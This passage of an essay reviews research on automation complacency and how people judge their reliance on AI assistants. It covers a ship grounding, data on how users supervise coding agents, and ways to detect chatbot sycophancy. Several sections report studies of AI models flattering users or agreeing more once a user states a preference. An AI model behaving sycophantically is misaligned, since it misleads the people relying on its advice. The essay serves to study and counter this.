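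Trust in the GPS also affected how the officers interpreted what they saw. Shortly before seven, the chief officer found an object on the radar about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but the GPS put the ship on course, so he took it for the right buoy. It was probably one that marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. His successor could not find the next buoy but told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. Meanwhile, the crews of two fishing boats had noticed a cruise ship where large cruise ships didn't usually go, and one crew tried to radio it.

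The master had been at sea for 32 years, and the chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months as a watch officer on this ship. But none of the officers had worked with an integrated bridge system like this one before joining the company's ships. The NTSB also blamed the company's training, the system's design, and international standards. It suggested that, because the GPS had been dependable for three and a half years, the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary.

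### When it makes sense not to check

A single accident can make almost any habit look negligent. The officers had presumably plotted positions the same way on many safe voyages, which nobody investigated.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a similar objection to the laboratory research. Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked, then show that the person looked less often.

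Suppose the café owner has her assistant turn her notes into orders for her suppliers. One order in 50 contains a mistake, and each mistake costs her £40 in wasted or missing stock. Checking an order takes five minutes of her time, which she values at £2, and always reveals a mistake if there is one. Over 500 orders, she can expect ten mistakes costing £400 in total. Checking every order would cost her £1,000, so she is better off accepting the mistakes. Checking pays only if the share of orders with a mistake is above:

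£2 ÷ £40 = 5%

Now suppose an update raises the share of orders with mistakes to one in ten. Over the next 500 orders, the mistakes will cost her £2,000, and she ought to check every order. But if she never checks, she may not find out about the change for a long time.

Occasional spot checks offer some protection against this. Checking one order in ten costs her £100 per 500 orders and saves £40 on average by catching one mistake, for a net cost of £60. If the checks revealed a decline like this one, they could save her up to £1,000 over 500 orders. Even so, after the update she would on average let nine mistakes through before catching the first. An investigator who looked only at those nine might call her complacent, although her policy was reasonable given what she knew.

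Whether checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes. A business owner may sensibly stop checking an assistant's advice on orders, but she would be complacent if she let that habit carry over to a lease. If a bad lease could cost her £50,000, a 1% chance that the assistant has missed something serious is an expected loss of £500, which easily justifies spending an afternoon checking last year's accounts.

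In their 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues did not calculate an ideal rate of checking, and they had told people to concentrate on the other two tasks, so a low detection rate alone would prove little. But people whose program varied in reliability caught far more failures than people whose program's reliability stayed constant, although both groups received the same instructions and had the same average number of failures to catch. The researchers had earlier reported no significant difference between the groups on the other tasks. The constant group could apparently have caught more failures without doing much worse on those tasks, which is much better evidence of complacency than the missed failures alone.

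In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further than Moray and Inagaki, arguing that the label "complacency" explains nothing. If investigators conclude that a crew missed a fault because it was complacent, and their only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the fault, they have merely renamed the failure. Merritt and colleagues agree that defining complacency by its assumed outcome is somewhat circular.

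The criticism applies to many accident reports and to much casual talk about lazy users, but it is weaker against studies that measure attention separately, as the eye-tracking experiments did. Researchers have also tried to propose a mechanism. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulated network that reproduces the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the recovery when people periodically regain manual control. A simulation can't show that people work the same way, but it offers an explanation that experiments could disprove.

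The *Royal Majesty* also shows how little the word "complacency" adds. It is more informative to know that the receiver chirped for one second, that the alarm compared two versions of the same estimate, and that nobody had a procedure for comparing the GPS with the Loran-C. A company could fix each of these problems, whereas telling officers not to be complacent would probably have achieved little.

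### How people supervise AI agents

The closest modern equivalents of the ship's officers are the people who supervise AI agents, systems that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, change as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

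Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. On this measure alone, people check less as they become used to the tool. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops.)

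Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users look at each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit a rise from 5% to 9% of turns, which is nearly a doubling but still leaves about 91% uninterrupted.

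The strategy explanation is plausible, but the figures can't confirm it. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it, so some of the increase in interruptions would follow from the change of settings. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different, when they started, from those who gave up after ten. Most importantly, Anthropic did not measure how many of the agent's mistakes each group let through, which would distinguish a better strategy from neglect.

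People also supervise less closely when the work is harder. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so supervising less closely may be sensible. But it means people look at a smaller share of the steps in work where mistakes may be harder to find.

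Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are for safe, routine commands and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. So the company had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

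Research on complacency would predict the fall from 17% to 5%, since each harmless request gives a person more reason to expect the next one to be harmless. But the fall is only a small part of the problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session. Many of them may never have read the requests closely.

These results have limitations. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing of theirs, and by Moray and Inagaki's reasoning they had little to gain from reading every request. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Anthropic also published the figures to support a product change, in which an automated check took over most of these approvals. Still, the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and if the requests were there to catch such commands, it is hard to see how approving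 it 86% of the time could be a good checking strategy.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user found a fault, because seeing a plan may help people realise that they want something different. But the gap suggests that people save their attention for the points where their judgement seems to matter. This supports the view that users change how they check, although the experiment shows that they also neglect one of the checks they are supposed to make.

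This is mildly encouraging for the café owner. A plan for a second shop is closer to the plans that users often rejected than to the commands they approved with little scrutiny, so she may well read it critically. But she would be comparing it with what she wants, and a plan that leaves out the bakery may match that perfectly.

### Whether people question polished work

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. An automated tool recorded whether the user showed each of eleven behaviours that the researchers considered signs of skilful use. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for output such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

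Users who were getting an artifact gave more direction and less scrutiny:

| Behaviour | Difference when the conversation produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 percentage points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work over several exchanges | +9.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

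The largest fall was in pointing out missing context, which is the behaviour closest to noticing that an objection is absent. One explanation, which fits Nguyen's argument about the feeling of clarity, is that work that looks finished doesn't seem to need questioning.

Anthropic offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, since someone designing a web page cares mainly about how it looks and whether it works. Users may also test the result outside the conversation, by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague, and the study would not see this. The study can't distinguish among these explanations because it compared different conversations and did not vary how polished the output was.

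Across the whole sample, people who refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. This suggests that putting more effort into directing an assistant doesn't in itself make users less critical. Yet conversations with artifacts involved more refinement and less questioning, so something about these tasks or their output seems to reduce questioning. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people the same advice as either a plain reply or a finished document, with the same consideration left out of both.

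Even if users of these tools have mostly changed how they check, stepping in only when something seems wrong won't help them notice an objection the assistant leaves out. Like the ship's officers, they would be waiting for a warning that this fault could not trigger.

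## Whether people can judge their own reliance

If people judge their own reliance well, they can correct it without noticing any change in their assistant. A café owner, for example, may never notice that her assistant objects less often, but she might notice that she now asks it about every decision and hasn't opened last year's accounts since the spring.

She could ask herself how often she uses the assistant, how much it helps, how good the resulting work is, and whether it has changed her mind. Her chat history would show how often she uses it. To work out how much time it saves, she would need to know how long the same job takes without it, and she would need someone to mark the work to know how good it is. To tell whether it changed her mind about the lease, she would have to know what she would have decided if she had never asked it. We might therefore expect people to judge frequency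 best.

### How often they use it

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that people can finish alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or reviewing a water bottle in one sentence. They gave 498 Americans four tasks each, with a chatbot just below the answer box, and recorded who typed a prompt. They asked a separate sample of people whether they would prefer to do the tasks alone or with AI.

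| | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |

On five of the tasks, an average of 2.3% said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI on simple tasks, but their experiment can't show this for any individual because it measured preferences and behaviour in different people. The researchers separated the groups so that stating a preference wouldn't influence what someone did next. They also asked what people preferred, not what they expected to do. A person can prefer to do her own sums and still use a chatbot that is right in front of her, especially in a paid online study. A single prompt counted as use, even if she typed it out of curiosity or to check an answer she already had. The gap between preferences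 and behaviour does suggest that people's intentions are a poor guide to how often they will use a handy tool.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares participants' descriptions of how they used chatbots with chat logs they later donated, which the researchers sorted by the role the chatbot had played. Only 12 of 52 participants correctly named their most frequent use. They tended to underestimate "oracle" uses, in which people ask a chatbot subjective personal questions. When an oracle use was among a person's three most frequent uses in the logs, that person had ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses.

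Some participants may have known about these conversations but been reluctant to mention them. People might also know roughly how much they use a chatbot overall, since the result concerns only kinds of use. But sycophancy seems to do the most harm in the conversations participants under-reported, and a user who thinks of her assistant as a tool for invoices would see little reason to worry about flattery.

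### How much it helps

Yu and colleagues also had 600 people predict how long the tasks would take, and timed 1,001 people who did them either alone or with AI. People expected a task to take 99 seconds alone and 43 with AI. Tasks actually took 94 seconds alone and 86 with AI, so AI saved 7.5 seconds instead of the expected 55.7. On the easy versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower. Writing a prompt took 49 seconds on average, longer than dealing with the reply, even though people copied 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions.

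People were nearly right about how long they would take alone, so most of their error came from misjudging the chatbot. But everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot, whether or not it suited the task. Someone who uses AI only where it helps would save more time than these figures suggest.

Experience did not correct the mistake, at least within one sitting. In another experiment, 592 people could choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had just done two other tasks with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had done them alone. The first group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, though on average both groups still agreed.

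Even experienced professionals can misjudge how AI affects work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. In an article on AI and coding productivity, Dubach (2026) calls this a 39-point perception gap.

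This is better evidence of misjudgement than the timing of sums, because the developers had done the work they were estimating, both with and without AI. There were only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they estimated.

The slowdown is out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the first experiment (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't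 want to do without it. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

A developer who wrongly felt 20% faster in early 2025 may therefore have been about right in feeling the same a year later, without becoming a better judge. The follow-up does not compare how much faster developers felt with how much faster they were, but METR warns that the very high speed-ups some of them report can be quite unreliable.

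The refusals also bear on whether people can judge their own reliance. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who no longer does any of the work by hand can't compare working with and without the tool to judge how much it is helping.

### How well they did

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right. In a second study, the researchers added a group without AI and promised everyone a small payment for an accurate estimate.

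| | Correct, out of 20 | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study, ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points, but participants still overestimated their scores by about the same amount. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes this work as showing that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI. The first study gives some support for that, since its participants seemed more overconfident than an earlier sample who had done the same problems unaided. But in the second study, which had its own comparison group, the gap was no wider with AI.

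Their confidence also matched their accuracy poorly. In the first study, it averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer from the same person, the correct answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

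Participants seem to have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Fernandes and colleagues judged from people's descriptions that 59% had relied on it heavily, pasting in questions and taking the answers without much scrutiny. Anyone who does that and overrates ChatGPT by four problems will overrate their own score by about as much. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI were slightly less accurate in judging their own performance.

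Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, tested a situation closer to a missing objection than a logic problem with a right answer. They asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and offered them plans written by GPT-4 from which the researchers had deleted a key step. In an experiment with 300 people, those randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice became more confident both in the AI and in their own planning. People who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

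People chose how far to rely on the advice, so those who relied on it most may already have been less careful planners. Only the rise in confidence comes from a randomised comparison. Still, the café owner could easily end up like them, with a fuller plan than she would have written alone, more faith in her own planning, and no mention of the bakery.

### Whether it changed their minds

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured influence that people might not notice. They had 120 people watch moving dots for a second and estimate what percentage were moving from left to right. After each estimate, participants decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before seeing it. They did 30 rounds with each of three algorithms. One was always right, one overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and one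 was right on average but erratic. Because participants gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, any change in their estimates had to come from what they had picked up in earlier rounds.

People's own estimates drifted upwards by about 2 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error shrank by about 1.5 points with the accurate one. Glickman and Sharot used two methods to put these effects on a common scale, and found them equal in size with both. But participants reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

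Drift in one direction and a fall in error are different measures, so whether they are equal depends on how one is converted into the other. The drift was also small compared with a 25-point bias, so people who said the biased algorithm had influenced them little were not far wrong in absolute terms, but they wrongly thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The drift did grow over time among another 50 people, who worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of rounds. Their estimates shifted by 5 points on average.

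*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error among shoppers. In the study, 278 people rated four Amazon products from the description alone, then again after reading an AI summary and after reading some customer reviews. The AI summary changed people's ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but people ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%.

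Helpfulness isn't quite the same as influence. If an AI summary puts a shopper off a camera and the reviews then confirm its complaints, she may reasonably say that the reviews helped her more, even though the summary had already lowered her rating. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. But the summaries affected their participants even though they were sceptical of AI and some said that they listened to people over AI. People can evidently be wary of a source without knowing how much it has influenced them.

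### Inferring one's own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people mostly can't observe what causes their judgements, which would make these mistakes unsurprising. In one experiment they described, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of people chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

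According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own judgements by looking for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining a stranger's behaviour. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in the same year. Students read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied certain details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee in the interview. For most judgements, students' reports of how much each detail had affected them bore little relation to its real effect. But the reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file and had only been told which details it might contain. When students judged the applicant's intelligence, both the reports and the guesses were accurate. So people can correctly report what influenced them when the common-sense explanation is correct.

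This fits the experiment with the moving dots. Someone who assumes that only good advisers are persuasive would say that the accurate algorithm influenced them more, without needing to observe any influence. Similarly, the café owner could assume that she listens to good arguments and ignores flattery, and conclude that her assistant's praise didn't affect her decision.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's experiments asked people to report something they could not have seen. The effect of position appears only in a comparison of many shoppers, and any one of them might have chosen the pair on the right for some other reason. This partly excuses the shoppers, but someone who uses an AI assistant has the same problem, because she sees a single decision and has no group to compare it with.

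People can even explain choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained the supposed choice, sometimes citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the wrong photograph had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

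In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had answered, and then asked them to discuss their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own, and many argued for it.

Someone who takes an idea from a chatbot could likewise come to defend it as her own, though this is more plausible for minor points than for major decisions. The café owner would notice if someone changed her decision to sign a lease to a refusal, but she might not remember that the assistant first suggested a five-year term or that the sales forecast was its guess.

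### Seeing bias in other people

A user who learns all this may still think it applies mainly to others. In 2002, Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to Stanford students, who rated themselves less prone to them than the average American. In another experiment, people who had rated themselves above average on various good qualities read that most people do this and that it is a bias. About three-quarters still said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

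According to Pronin, people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward. Someone who searches her own thoughts for bias finds the reasons she is aware of, and these seem sound. This may partly explain why most of the students in the debugging experiment did not notice the assistant's sycophancy.

Teaching people how little introspection reveals can reduce the blind spot, at least in what they say about themselves. In a 2007 experiment by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people who first read about these limits no longer claimed to be less biased than others. The experiment did not test whether they became any less biased.

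### When the checking itself slips

Koch adds, drawing on the work of the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, that the skills people need to do something well are often the same skills they need to recognise whether they have done it well. This applies to checking an assistant's work. If the café owner gets worse at seeing what a plan leaves out, she also gets worse at noticing that she has missed something.

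Suppose her assistant prepares 100 supplier orders a month and makes a mistake in ten of them. In January she checks every order carefully and finds all ten. By June she checks only 30 and finds three. If she goes by the number of mistakes she finds, the assistant seems to have improved greatly. She can avoid this error by dividing by the number of orders checked, since three in 30 is still 10%. But if her checks have also become hasty and catch only half of the mistakes, she will find one or two in 30, and the assistant's error rate will seem to have halved. She can't correct for this, because she doesn't know how many mistakes she overlooked.

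The circularity is therefore only partial. A person can notice that she checks less often, because that only requires counting. If she has merely got out of the habit of reading the accounts, she can still read them well when she returns to them. Judging her own reliance is hardest when she has lost the ability to recognise a fault, or never had it.

It is unclear how often this happens with AI. The best-known evidence for the general claim is that people with low scores overestimate themselves the most, but some researchers think this is largely a statistical artefact. In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared among people using ChatGPT. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) identified 584 empirical papers. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports.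 To report whether they have become worse at checking, people have to use the same ability that may have declined.

### Where self-estimates hold up

The evidence suggests that people have some insight into their own reliance. In the experiment with Amazon products, participants' rankings of the sources matched the sources' actual influence about two-thirds of the time. People in the timing experiments predicted almost exactly how much mental effort a task would take with AI (1.76 on a seven-point scale, against 1.74 in practice), although they overestimated how hard it would be without AI.

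AI doesn't always leave people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, and every group scored higher on average than it had predicted. People who had used AI with no further help underestimated their scores by 0.53 points, and people without AI by 0.93, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence was also a better guide to which answers were correct than in the study with ChatGPT. When a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence rating about 70% of the time in the group with AI alone and 75% in the group without AI, and the groups did not differ significantly.

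It is uncertain why people overestimated themselves in one study and underestimated themselves in another. Psychologists have long found that people tend to overestimate their results on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, so the test's difficulty may matter more than whether people used AI.

Koch describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking. These workers were apparently somewhat aware of a change in their own behaviour. But a survey can't show whether they had cut back as much as they thought, or only where less effort was appropriate.

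### Relying too little

People who misjudge their own ability may also rely on AI too little. Koch summarises an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes a similar tendency in people who used AI to help spot deception. The more they believed they outperformed the model, the further their judgements were from the model's (a correlation of 0.34).

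That correlation doesn't by itself show a mistake, since people who really are better than the model should depart from it. Participants with the less accurate model were indeed more inclined to think they were better than it. But the correlation and the result from He and colleagues together make it hard to tell whether a given user relies on AI too much or too little. Participants in the ChatGPT study overrated their results while mostly accepting the AI's answers, whereas those in the study by He and colleagues overrated themselves and rejected good advice. Telling all users to trust themselves more would probably help some and harm others.

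Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, meaning whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. They argue that ratings of trust don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A user can distrust a system and still follow its advice, as some participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

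People can estimate accurately how often they follow an assistant's advice without knowing whether they follow it when it is good, which matters more. Suppose the café owner receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good, and she follows 80. If she follows all the good ones and none of the bad, she has relied on the assistant exactly as she should. If she follows four in five whatever their quality, she will accept 16 bad recommendations and reject 16 good ones. In both cases she would be right to say that she follows about 80% of its advice, and she could tell which case was hers only by finding out which recommendations were good.

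## Checks that do not depend on the user's impression

Users who can't rely on their impression of an assistant's replies can still make comparisons that don't depend on it. Some Reddit users did this informally by submitting weak plans or trying the same prompt on a rival assistant. With a set procedure and a written record, such checks can reveal things that months of ordinary use would not, though each one misses something.

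### Writing down an answer first

Before a café owner asks an AI assistant about a lease, she can write down what she would do, how sure she is and why. She then asks her question without revealing any of this, and afterwards writes her final decision next to the first one. If she does this for a few dozen decisions, she can count how often the assistant changed her mind and, once she knows the outcomes, how often the change was for the better.

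*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used the same method. Participants answered questions, read an AI's analysis and then revised their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but some people swapped a correct answer for a wrong one, at a rate of 6.6% with the most harmful model. The researchers needed the first answers to measure both the gain and the harm.

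*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements in which people who judged a case before seeing an incorrect AI assessment judged it more accurately than people who saw the assessment first. Writing down an answer before consulting the AI therefore preserves a judgement the AI hasn't influenced. The comparison doesn't show that this protects the final decision, because people made the more accurate judgements before seeing the AI's assessment.

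She should also keep her answer out of the prompt. When users disagree with a model, they usually express doubt and name another answer at the same time. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the two and found that, for short factual questions, naming the other answer caused almost all of the change in the model's replies.

This check measures the assistant's influence on the user, which people misjudged in the experiments with moving dots. It can't reveal an objection that neither the user nor the assistant thought of.

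### The same case from the other side

The café owner can open two new conversations with memory switched off and give both the same facts. In one she says she is inclined to sign the lease, and in the other she says she is inclined not to. If the bakery comes up only in the second reply, she has found an objection the assistant left out of the first. Conlon and Schwardmann detected their chatbot's slant in a similar way, by comparing people who leaned in opposite directions. Replies also vary by chance, so she should run each version two or three times.

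A user who wants yes-or-no advice can ask about each option in turn. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models this way on 20 decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. If an assistant says that each name is the better choice, the user can't rely on its approval of either.

In a personal dispute, the user can present the case as someone else's. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, gave models disputes from Reddit both in the first person and in a neutral third-person version. They scored each model from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the model was no more lenient towards people asking about their own case. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. A user who runs this test on a leading model will therefore probably find no extra leniency.

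Isley and colleagues point out that passing a check doesn't show that an assistant will challenge users in general. When the user in Parikh's test said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models.

The user also has to compare the verdicts and ignore the tone. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite blunt human comments so that they acknowledged the other person's view and hedged more. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher on standard measures of sycophancy. A user could likewise dismiss an assistant as sycophantic when it had disagreed with her politely.

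### Questions instead of statements

A café owner can tell the assistant what they believe ("My takings are up 30%, so a second shop will do well") or just ask, "Would a second shop do well?" In *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured how much this difference matters.

One study used 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each question as ten statements. The statements varied in how certain they were, whose belief they expressed, and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 questions and statements ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour, though it would have been better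 to use two models that were not being tested.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy, and statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Among statements, those with "I am convinced that" drew the most sycophancy and plain assertions drew the least. Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. The table converts their estimates into odds ratios, where × 0.5 means a treatment halved the odds of a reply scoring above any given point on the scale.

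| Treatment of the user's statement | Change in log-odds | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model rewords it as a question | −1.68 | × 0.19 |
| The same model rewords it as a question, then answers | −0.97 | × 0.38 |
| The model is told not to be sycophantic | −0.62 | × 0.54 |
| "I believe" becomes "the user believes" | −0.23 | × 0.79 |

(The last row comes from a separate comparison that used only first-person statements.)

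These are large effects on a mild problem, since the median reply scored only 1 out of 15. The scoring also accounts for part of the gap between questions and statements, because a reply can hardly agree too much with an opinion the user hasn't given. The graders did not check whether replies to questions raised more or better objections. Even so, withholding an opinion takes no extra effort and seems to remove most of what the assistant would otherwise agree with.

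The wording of the question also affects the answer. On average, the models in Parikh's test answered yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. When the prompt named both cats, the figure was 31%. The café owner would therefore do better to ask whether to sign now or wait a year than whether she should sign. The question is also much less useful if she stated her preference a sentence earlier, or if the assistant remembers it from last week.

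Sounding unsure does not guard against sycophancy. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". This seems to conflict with the finding by Dubois and colleagues that certainty increases sycophancy, but one test scored the manner of paragraphs and the other counted yes answers. Adding "maybe" may also make the claim easier to accept.

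Rewording a statement reduces sycophancy without measuring it. To measure it, the user can send both versions and see whether the advice changes.

### A fixed set of prompts

A user can check whether an assistant has changed by saving 10 or 20 prompts with the assistant's replies and running the prompts again after each update. The user should send each prompt several times, in new conversations, and record the date and settings. Comparing old and new replies with memory off shows whether the model or its instructions have changed. Comparing replies with memory on and off on the same day shows how the user's stored history affects them.

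If a user sends an assistant the same prompts at intervals and saves the replies, a drop in objections can't mean that her plans have improved. She can hide the dates and shuffle the replies before judging them, so that expecting a decline doesn't bias her judgment.

A good set of tests presents the same problem under different kinds of pressure. *SyPS* (2026) asks models each question neutrally, then as a user who is completely sure, then as one who wants reassurance. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) includes other situations, such as a user who has already submitted an answer and only wants to confirm it. Such tests can be cheap. Parikh's costs about a dollar per model.

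A fixed set of prompts can miss sycophancy because developers may have trained their models against requests just like the ones in it. In most of the model families that Parikh tested, newer releases agreed less when a question ended in "right?". Someone who tested only that wording could miss sycophancy that appears with other wordings. One version of GPT-5.6 agreed 28 points less often with "right?" than with the neutral question, but 48 points more often after "I've settled on it". Parikh recommends changing the wording for each release while keeping the test design the same. A user can do this by keeping her old prompts and adding a few new ones each time.

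A user also can't tell from single prompts whether an assistant gives way over a long conversation. To test that, she would have to save a sequence of messages and resend them in the same order.

### A second reader

The café owner can show her plan to another assistant or a person and ask what is wrong with it. She shouldn't include the first assistant's reply, or say which option she prefers or that the plan is hers. If the second reader raises an objection that the first assistant didn't, she can check it herself.

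A user can quickly ask a second model, but this check isn't fully independent. Parikh found that stating a preference raised agreement in nearly every model tested. If the user reveals her preference to both assistants, both may well approve, and their agreement would give her little information.

A second model is also an unreliable judge of the first one's sycophancy. In Dubois and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave the same replies higher sycophancy scores than GPT-5 did, and the difference between the graders was nearly as large as the effect of the best treatment. Parikh used no model as a judge, reasoning that it would share the trait under test. Asking a model which of two replies raises more serious objections should be safer than asking it for a score, because its harshness or leniency would apply to both replies.

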